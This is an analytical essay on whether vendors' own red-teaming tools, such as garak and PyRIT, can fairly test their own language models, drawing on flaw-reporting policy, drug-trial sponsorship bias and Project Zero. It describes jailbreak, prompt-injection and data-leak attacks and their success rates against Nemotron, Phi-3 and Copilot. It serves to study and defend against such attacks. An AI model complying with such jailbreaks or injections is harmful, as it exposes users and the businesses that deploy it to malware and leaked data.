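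These people are involved because they know the attacks, and the lists would be worse without them. The lists don't rank products or settle disputes, so a vendor has little to gain from slanting an entry. A vendor could gain more from leaving out a risk, since companies often use such lists as checklists and may not test for a risk that isn't listed.

### The case for reporting to more than the vendor

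Shayne Longpre and colleagues from machine learning, security, law and policy argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that the makers of general-purpose AI systems need outsiders to find flaws, and that the ways of reporting those flaws are far less developed than in ordinary software security. They use "flaw" to cover safety problems as well as security ones.

Under one proposal, researchers would use a standard report, with details such as the system and version tested, how to reproduce the behaviour and which policy it breaks. Vendors would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith. Without that promise, someone whose testing breaks a chatbot's terms of service could lose their account or be sued.

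Their proposed shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected, which a single vendor's bounty programme can't do. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher reports it only to OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and the businesses that build on their models may not hear about it. Gruss made a similar point about EchoLeak when he said he hoped that publication would make other vendors "wake up".

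About 40 companies, including Microsoft, joined an initiative led by NVIDIA in July 2026, partly to find, fix and disclose flaws in AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't among the first members, so a jailbreak that affected the most widely used chatbots would have to be reported to their makers some other way. In April, an official at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE Program, had called for AI companies to be better represented in the program, according to the magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

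Vendors have practical reasons for keeping their rules narrow. In 2024 Google explained why it didn't pay for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say who is harmed. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. Google added that a model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks, in which case nobody could fix them all.

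The number of reports is another concern, especially now that language models can write them. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) says Google cut the standard rewards for flaws in Chrome, its web browser, because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed reports of little value. Google now asks for short reports with a working demonstration. Attack tools could create the same problem for reports about models, since one overnight scan can produce thousands of hits, many of them detector errors.

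Google's early figures suggest that outsiders' reports on AI can be as useful as other reports. Google received more than 140 in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as in its wider programme. By October 2025 it had paid over $430,000 for such reports, up from just over $50,000 a year earlier. But these programmes excluded jailbreaks, and the share of reports that led to changes might have been much lower if Google had accepted them.

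Google's reasons are stronger against paying for every jailbreak than against recording them. If a thousand people send in slightly different jailbreaks, Google can't fairly decide who was first, but it can still record which types recur and how dangerous the replies are. Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which avoids disputes over who was first. A standard report could also make sorting easier by giving staff the version and the number of successful attempts at the start.

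Longpre and colleagues' plan would still cost money and need experienced people to remove duplicates, check that reports are genuine and decide who should see a dangerous jailbreak before it is fixed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA was already looking for ways to automate parts of its triage because its staff is small and the number of ordinary software flaws is growing.

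## Can a seller's tool test the seller's products fairly?

When an outsider reports a flaw, the vendor has to answer somebody who has seen it. When a company scans its own model with its own tool, nobody outside may ever see the replies. A sceptic could argue against trusting such a scan in four steps:

1. The maintainer of an attack tool gains from some results and loses from others.
2. The maintainer makes choices that change the results, such as which attacks to include and how to detect success.
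3. Nobody outside the company reliably corrects those choices.
4. Therefore, nobody should trust the tool's results on the maintainer's own products.

Maintainers have a stake in the results, and their choices affect the scores, though the argument is not an accusation of cheating. It is less clear that the stake influences their choices, or that outsiders can't correct them.

### Evidence from drug trials

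Medicine offers the best evidence on whether having a stake in a result changes it, because companies pay for many trials of their own products. The main review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four others, from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

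Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

The reviewers also looked for the usual signs of a weak study, such as selective reporting or a predictable way of assigning patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they more often reported good blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks do not detect the cause of the bias.

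The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions the framing of the question and the design of the study as possible causes of the bias. A company might compare its new painkiller with a low dose of an old one, measure everything accurately and publish a favourable result. Similarly, a maintainer could compare its model with older ones, or leave out the attacks that its model handles worst, and every score would still be correct.

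Conclusions also matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored papers as in other papers. A doctor who read only the summary could think better of the drug than the results justified.

Sponsors' staff also usually take part in the work. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*. Academics entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractors in only one trial.

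This evidence doesn't prove that money changes results, because companies may mostly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Still, the pattern makes it reasonable to expect some bias in a company's favour when it tests its own product, even if all its staff are honest.

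### What doesn't carry over from medicine

A scan is much easier to repeat than a clinical trial, which takes years and needs patients. Anyone can download both garak and a Nemotron model, and NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker* explains how to scan a small Nemotron model on one's own machine, with seven replies per prompt. NVIDIA's instructions for the packaged version of garak use one of Microsoft's Phi-4 models as the example target.

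Larger models are harder to check. Nemotron 3 Super needs at least eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors, according to NVIDIA's model card, *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b* (2026), the document it published to describe the model. Few volunteers own that much hardware, though they could pay for access to a hosted copy.

A drug company also designs each trial around one product, whereas many people use garak on models unrelated to NVIDIA. A weak probe would make all those models look safe, so it wouldn't particularly benefit Nemotron. To favour Nemotron, garak's developers would need attacks that it resists unusually well, or a detector that recognises its refusals unusually well. They could build such a detector by accident if they tested new detectors mainly on the models they had at hand.

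Researchers have to register many medical trials before they begin, so outsiders can notice when the results never appear. Nobody registers scans of language models, so a company could run 20 and publish only the best one without outsiders knowing about the other 19.

### NVIDIA's results for Nemotron

NVIDIA has used garak on its own models since at least 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes scanning the model at several stages of development in ten categories, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and replay of training data. It summarises the outcome as "nominal to good performance".

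The model resisted fewer than 30% of the jailbreak attempts. It complied with some requests for malware, including blunt ones, and denied that certain prime numbers were prime. The researchers noted that training a model to be helpful also tends to make it easier to jailbreak.

A company that used its tool only for advertising would probably not have published that jailbreak score. But the score is hard to interpret, because the researchers give no pass rates for the other nine categories, no version number for garak and no garak scores for other models. It is therefore unclear whether a pass rate below 30% was unusual in 2024.

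The researchers compared Nemotron with Meta's Llama 3 70B on a different test, AEGIS, and found the two comparable. NVIDIA had made the AEGIS prompts and the classifier that judged the replies. The researchers acknowledged that the classifier marks some safe replies as unsafe and some unsafe replies as safe, and they planned to add human labels later.

"Nominal to good" is also a generous summary of results that include a jailbreak failure rate above 70%. This is a mild case of what the Cochrane reviewers found in sponsored trials, where the conclusions were more favorable than the data.

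Leon Derczynski, who leads garak, was on the model's alignment team. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA also lists him among the safety contributors to a more recent model. His knowledge of attacks is useful to the people training the models, but his work on both makes the tool and the models less separate than products from different companies would be.

Outsiders have given NVIDIA credit for publishing these tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) awards it a point for reporting adversarial testing, based on the Nemotron-4 report. It withholds the point for safety evaluations because the report contains no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scorers checked whether results existed, so a vendor can earn this credit with its own tool even if the tool's detectors are poor.

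NVIDIA's later documents vary in how they cover attack tools. One of its model cards, in a copy on GitCode, lists garak among the safety tests. NVIDIA writes in its risk assessment framework that it stores all relevant data from risk evaluation in its model cards. Yet none of the roughly 30 benchmark scores in the table on the Nemotron 3 Super card, most of them shown beside scores for Chinese and OpenAI models, comes from an attack tool.

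In the same card, NVIDIA warns that the model may be vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks because the company trained it so heavily to follow instructions. It advises customers to add guardrails. The warning is frank, but customers have to run the test to learn how often such attacks succeed.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained the model of that name to resist prompt injection, using one of the company's models as the attacker and another as the defender. A program counted an injection as resisted unless the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with the details the attacker wanted. An agent that obeyed the attacker in a slightly different way might therefore have passed.

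*EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which proposes a method for building protective software around agents, then tested the finished model as an agent. Without protection, 70.5% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 48.6% of indirect attacks, which reach an agent through material it reads. The researchers placed the model among the most vulnerable they had measured. With their protection, the success rates fell to 2.9% and 8.6%.

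The sample was small, with 105 attacks of each kind, and a vulnerable starting point makes the researchers' own defence look better. But NVIDIA's training, which NVIDIA had evaluated using its own models and program, evidently left a large gap.

### Meta's and Microsoft's results

Meta published CyberSecEval scores for its own models in 2023, but much less in its launch material for Llama 4. The model card mentions testing whether the model could automate cyberattacks and exploit vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found minimal detail and no figures. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited another company's model card with quantitative results in the same field.

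Microsoft's main published example of testing its own products is the Phi-3 family of small models. According to the paper on PyRIT, Microsoft's red team spent six weeks preparing and running tests before the release. The team tested 15 categories of harm, from hate speech to weapons, acting as both a less skilled attacker who asked directly for harmful content and a more skilled one who used encodings, translations into less common languages and published jailbreaks.

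The red team passed its findings to the developers, who retrained the model, and the team then tested it again. Microsoft calls this a "break-fix" cycle. A chart covering seven of the 15 categories shows a large drop in harmful replies from one of the models.

The paper omits the error rates of the scorers that produced these figures and the names of the open-source models used for comparison. The team cautioned that the percentages are inflated because it wrote the prompts to provoke harmful replies. That is a fair warning about the level of the scores, but the size of the improvement is also uncertain. If the second test used prompts like those that guided the retraining, some of the drop would come from training on similar attacks.

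Microsoft also reports using PyRIT on its Copilot assistants, but the paper gives no results for them. A business deciding whether to give Copilot access to its email would probably care more about those results than about the ones for Phi-3.

| Product | Tool | What the company published | What the document leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | garak | A general verdict; a jailbreak pass rate below 30% | Other pass rates; garak's version; competitors' garak scores |
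| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | None in the benchmark table | A warning about prompt injection and jailbreaks | Attack scores in the benchmark table |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Not specified | A statement that Meta had tested for help with cyberattacks | Figures and methods |
| Phi-3, 2024 | PyRIT | Harmful replies before and after retraining, in seven categories | Scorers' error rates; names of the comparison models |
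| Copilot | PyRIT | The fact that the red team used the tool | Results |

These documents don't show a vendor rigging its tool. The published scores include some bad ones. The gaps come from what the companies chose to release, and a neutral tool would not have prevented them.

### Why a vendor would want a tool that works

Vendors can run some tests that nobody else can. Microsoft's red team attacked Phi-3 while the developers could still change it. An outsider who began on the day of release would have found the same flaws after people had downloaded copies that nobody can recall. NVIDIA's researchers likewise scanned Nemotron-4 several times during development.

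A vendor has the staff and computing power to test on a large scale, and it can read the operator's instructions and the model's training data. An outsider has to guess whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

Probably the strongest reason to expect PyRIT's attacks to be real ones is that Microsoft's own red team relies on the tool. If Microsoft weakened PyRIT to make Copilot look safer, the team would miss more flaws and leave them for outsiders to find, and some of those outsiders would not report them. Outside researchers found EchoLeak, an attack that made Copilot leak company data, and Microsoft needed months to repair it.

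But a vendor's need for a good tool gives it more reason to keep the tool effective than to report the results fairly. The vendor can attack its product as hard as possible in private, then publish only one favourable chart.

### Project Zero

Google's Project Zero, founded in 2014, looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own Android and Chrome and competitors' products such as Windows and Apple's systems. It gives every vendor 90 days to make a fix available and states this deadline in a notice attached to each report (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team publishes the details 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets the deadline, and at the deadline otherwise.

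In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it states publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, its joint project with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

The first list of reports in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) included two to Microsoft about Windows, one to Dolby, and one about BigWave, a video component in Google's own Pixel phones. A separate column shows whether the vendor asked for extra time, so an outsider could see if Google's own products got more.

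Project Zero has also published totals for 2019 to 2021, when it made 376 reports under its standard deadline, including 96 to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google. By its count, Google took 44 days on average to fix a flaw, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Google received the third most reports, so the team doesn't appear to have been protecting it. Still, the totals depend on where the team chose to look. If it had spent twice as long on Windows as on Chrome, Microsoft would probably have received more reports even if the two products were equally safe.

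Vendors have complained about the deadline more than about favouritism. In January 2015, Microsoft objected publicly when Project Zero released details of a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled fix. Under an earlier version of the policy, the 90 days had to cover both writing the fix and getting users to install it. Vendors complained that this left most users too little time, according to NetSec.news' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Google responded by adding a 30-day grace period. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the 2025 change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

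Google's Project Zero is good evidence that a company can test its own products fairly, but its fairness comes from features that attack tools for language models mostly lack. Microsoft can check a reported flaw in Windows by trying it, so it would soon expose a false report. The team also commits in advance to publishing the flaws it finds, whatever they are and whomever they embarrass.

A maintainer could copy the second feature. NVIDIA, for example, could publicly commit to scanning Nemotron and five competing models with each new version of garak, and to publishing every result and reply within 30 days. No maintainer of the four tools is known to have made such a commitment. Project Zero also publishes individual flaws and doesn't declare any product safe, so Google can't use its work to certify Chrome.

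### Readable code and forks

Open code lets outsiders correct the most obvious kind of bias. If PyRIT gave Copilot special treatment, somebody would probably find it. The researchers at Fujitsu could measure garak's detectors only because they had access to the code and the replies.

Less obvious bias, such as a list of refusal phrases that fits one company's model better than another's, doesn't show in the code. To find it, somebody has to run the tool on both models and read the replies. Some parts are also closed, such as the attacker model in Microsoft's paid scans.

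Medical research gives another reason to be cautious about relying on openness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Among trials whose full protocol was available, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the others. This gap could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that making the protocol available stopped results from favouring sponsors.

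Users who distrust a maintainer can also fork the tool. PyRIT had 266 forks on GitHub by July 2024, according to Microsoft, but GitHub counts any personal copy as a fork, and most people make one to prepare a change for the official version. No one is known to have started a competing version of garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or CyberSecEval because they thought the maintainer favoured its own products.

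Some outsiders build on a copy of garak for other reasons. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots based on Large Language Models* (2025) adds its own measure of risk to garak and keeps the altered code in a separate repository. This shows that a fork is feasible, but a neutral edition would need far more work, since its maintainers would have to keep up with new attacks and check the detectors against each new model.

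The lack of such forks may mean that users have found no bias worth the trouble, or that nobody has looked closely enough. The second explanation is at least plausible, given the lack of outside checks on Nemotron and Phi.

### Several tools, and one from a government

A customer can test each vendor's model with another vendor's tool. Microsoft and NVIDIA have little reason to help each other's products, such as Copilot and Nemotron, so a model that does well on both PyRIT and garak has passed two tests whose maintainers have different interests. In the 2024 Fujitsu comparison, Llama 3 came first or second on every tool, including three that Meta doesn't maintain, which gives this method some support.

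Rankings are more useful than absolute scores here, because two tools can give the same model very different scores. The tools also share some weaknesses. Their developers take many attacks from the same published papers, so the tools will probably all lack any attack that no researcher has described. If two tools use the same OpenAI model as their judge, they may agree only because both repeat its mistakes.

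Inspect belongs to the British government's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, chips or guardrails. It mainly provides software for running tests, so users still have to choose the tests, and some of these, such as CyberSecEval 4, come from vendors.

Even so, an adaptation can correct some of the vendor's choices, as when the developers who adapted CyberSecEval 4 held back two parts of it. That is more scrutiny than a customer gets from running Meta's code directly. A government institute also faces pressure, since it depends largely on the companies' cooperation to see their models before release, but it doesn't lose sales when a British model scores badly.

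### A minimum accuracy, and outside audits

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu wanted regulators to set a minimum accuracy for detectors. This would rule out the worst ones, such as the garak detector that was right 2% of the time in 2026. It would do less to prevent favouritism, because a detector can meet the minimum with equal accuracy on two companies' models and still distort the comparison between them.

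A better rule would limit missed attacks and false alarms separately for each model in a comparison. Somebody would have to label each model's replies by hand, and do it again whenever a vendor released a new model. Vendors would probably need to pay for the labelling without choosing who did it.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Neither seems to specify who should supply the evaluators' tools.

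An independent auditor can still depend on the vendor. If an auditor with no stake in NVIDIA runs garak on Nemotron with the default settings, the auditor has no reason to hide a bad result, but NVIDIA's developers chose the probes, the detectors and the threshold. The auditor's signature would therefore make the score look more independent than it is.

Company commitments don't show whether such testing is fair either. NVIDIA's safety framework promises comprehensive testing and cites the company's support for garak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes that passage as evidence about NVIDIA's methods. It scores the company 0% on testing frequency because the framework promises a "relatively high frequency" without naming an interval. The assessment judged NVIDIA's plan and did not check whether garak was a suitable tool for NVIDIA to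 use on its own products.

A vendor can also hire a toolmaker. Amazon worked with Chatterbox Labs, a testing company, while developing its Nova models, focusing on jailbreak attempts, according to Red Hat's *AI trust through open collaboration*. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, has since bought Chatterbox Labs, so its testing tool now belongs to a platform vendor too. A rule requiring independent tools would have to cover cases where the toolmaker is sold.

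### Finding flaws in one's own application

The sceptical argument is weakest for a bank or a shop that wants to find flaws in its own chatbot. The company can read the replies that the tool marked as failures and decide whether they matter. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, whether the detector comes from NVIDIA or a university.

Missed flaws are the greater risk, and a maintainer's commercial interest could affect which flaws its tool misses. If the bank's chatbot runs on one of OpenAI's models and the bank tests it with Promptfoo, OpenAI both made the model and maintains the list of attacks. Adding a second tool maintained by someone else reduces this risk at little cost. The bank should also read a sample of the replies that the tool marked as safe, because the list of failures leaves out any that the detector missed.

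For this purpose, a seller's tool is good enough to use on the seller's products, and often better than anything the bank could write.

### Comparing vendors' models

Small biases matter much more when a customer is choosing between two vendors, because a detector that misclassifies one model's responses more often than the other's can reverse their ranking, and the customer can't tell this from the final scores.

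A fair comparison requires precautions that none of the tools applies by default. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, describes some it took when testing several vendors' models. Its red team wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting a particular model. A member of the safety team who had not written prompts or seen any replies then chose among them. This kept the prompts from concentrating on one model's known weaknesses. Scale also has an interest in the results, since Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, but readers can judge the procedure separately from that interest.

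The customer could also skip the detector and have two people each label a random sample of 400 replies per model, without knowing which model wrote each reply. If 30% of the attacks succeeded, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way. At 30 seconds a reply, each person would need a little over three hours per model, which is not much time for a company about to sign a large contract.

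Without steps like these, buyers shouldn't choose between a seller's model and its competitors based only on a comparison from the seller's tool. They should check even a large gap with another company's tool, since a guardrail around one of the models could explain it.

### Certifying a model as safe

The sceptic is right that a scan cannot certify a model, because it can prove that the model has a weakness but not that it has none. If a tool sends 1,000 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, even with a perfect detector. At that rate, about 3,000 of every million such messages from users would succeed. The test also provides no information about attacks that the tool lacks.

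Those limits apply to every tool, whoever maintains it. A certificate adds another problem because its readers rarely see the replies, the settings or the abandoned earlier scans, so they have to trust the issuer, who in this case also sells the model. NVIDIA's developers say that garak's results lack scientific validity, and readers would have to ignore that warning to rely on a certificate based on them.

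A bad result from a seller's tool deserves more trust than a good one. NVIDIA had no reason to exaggerate Nemotron's weakness to jailbreaks, so a customer can take the pass rate below 30% seriously, allowing for errors in the detector. If NVIDIA had reported 98%, the customer would have needed to know which probes it had run, how often the detector missed a successful attack and how many other scans the company had run. An auditor could supply those details, but only if the vendor handed over the full logs and let the auditor choose the attacks.
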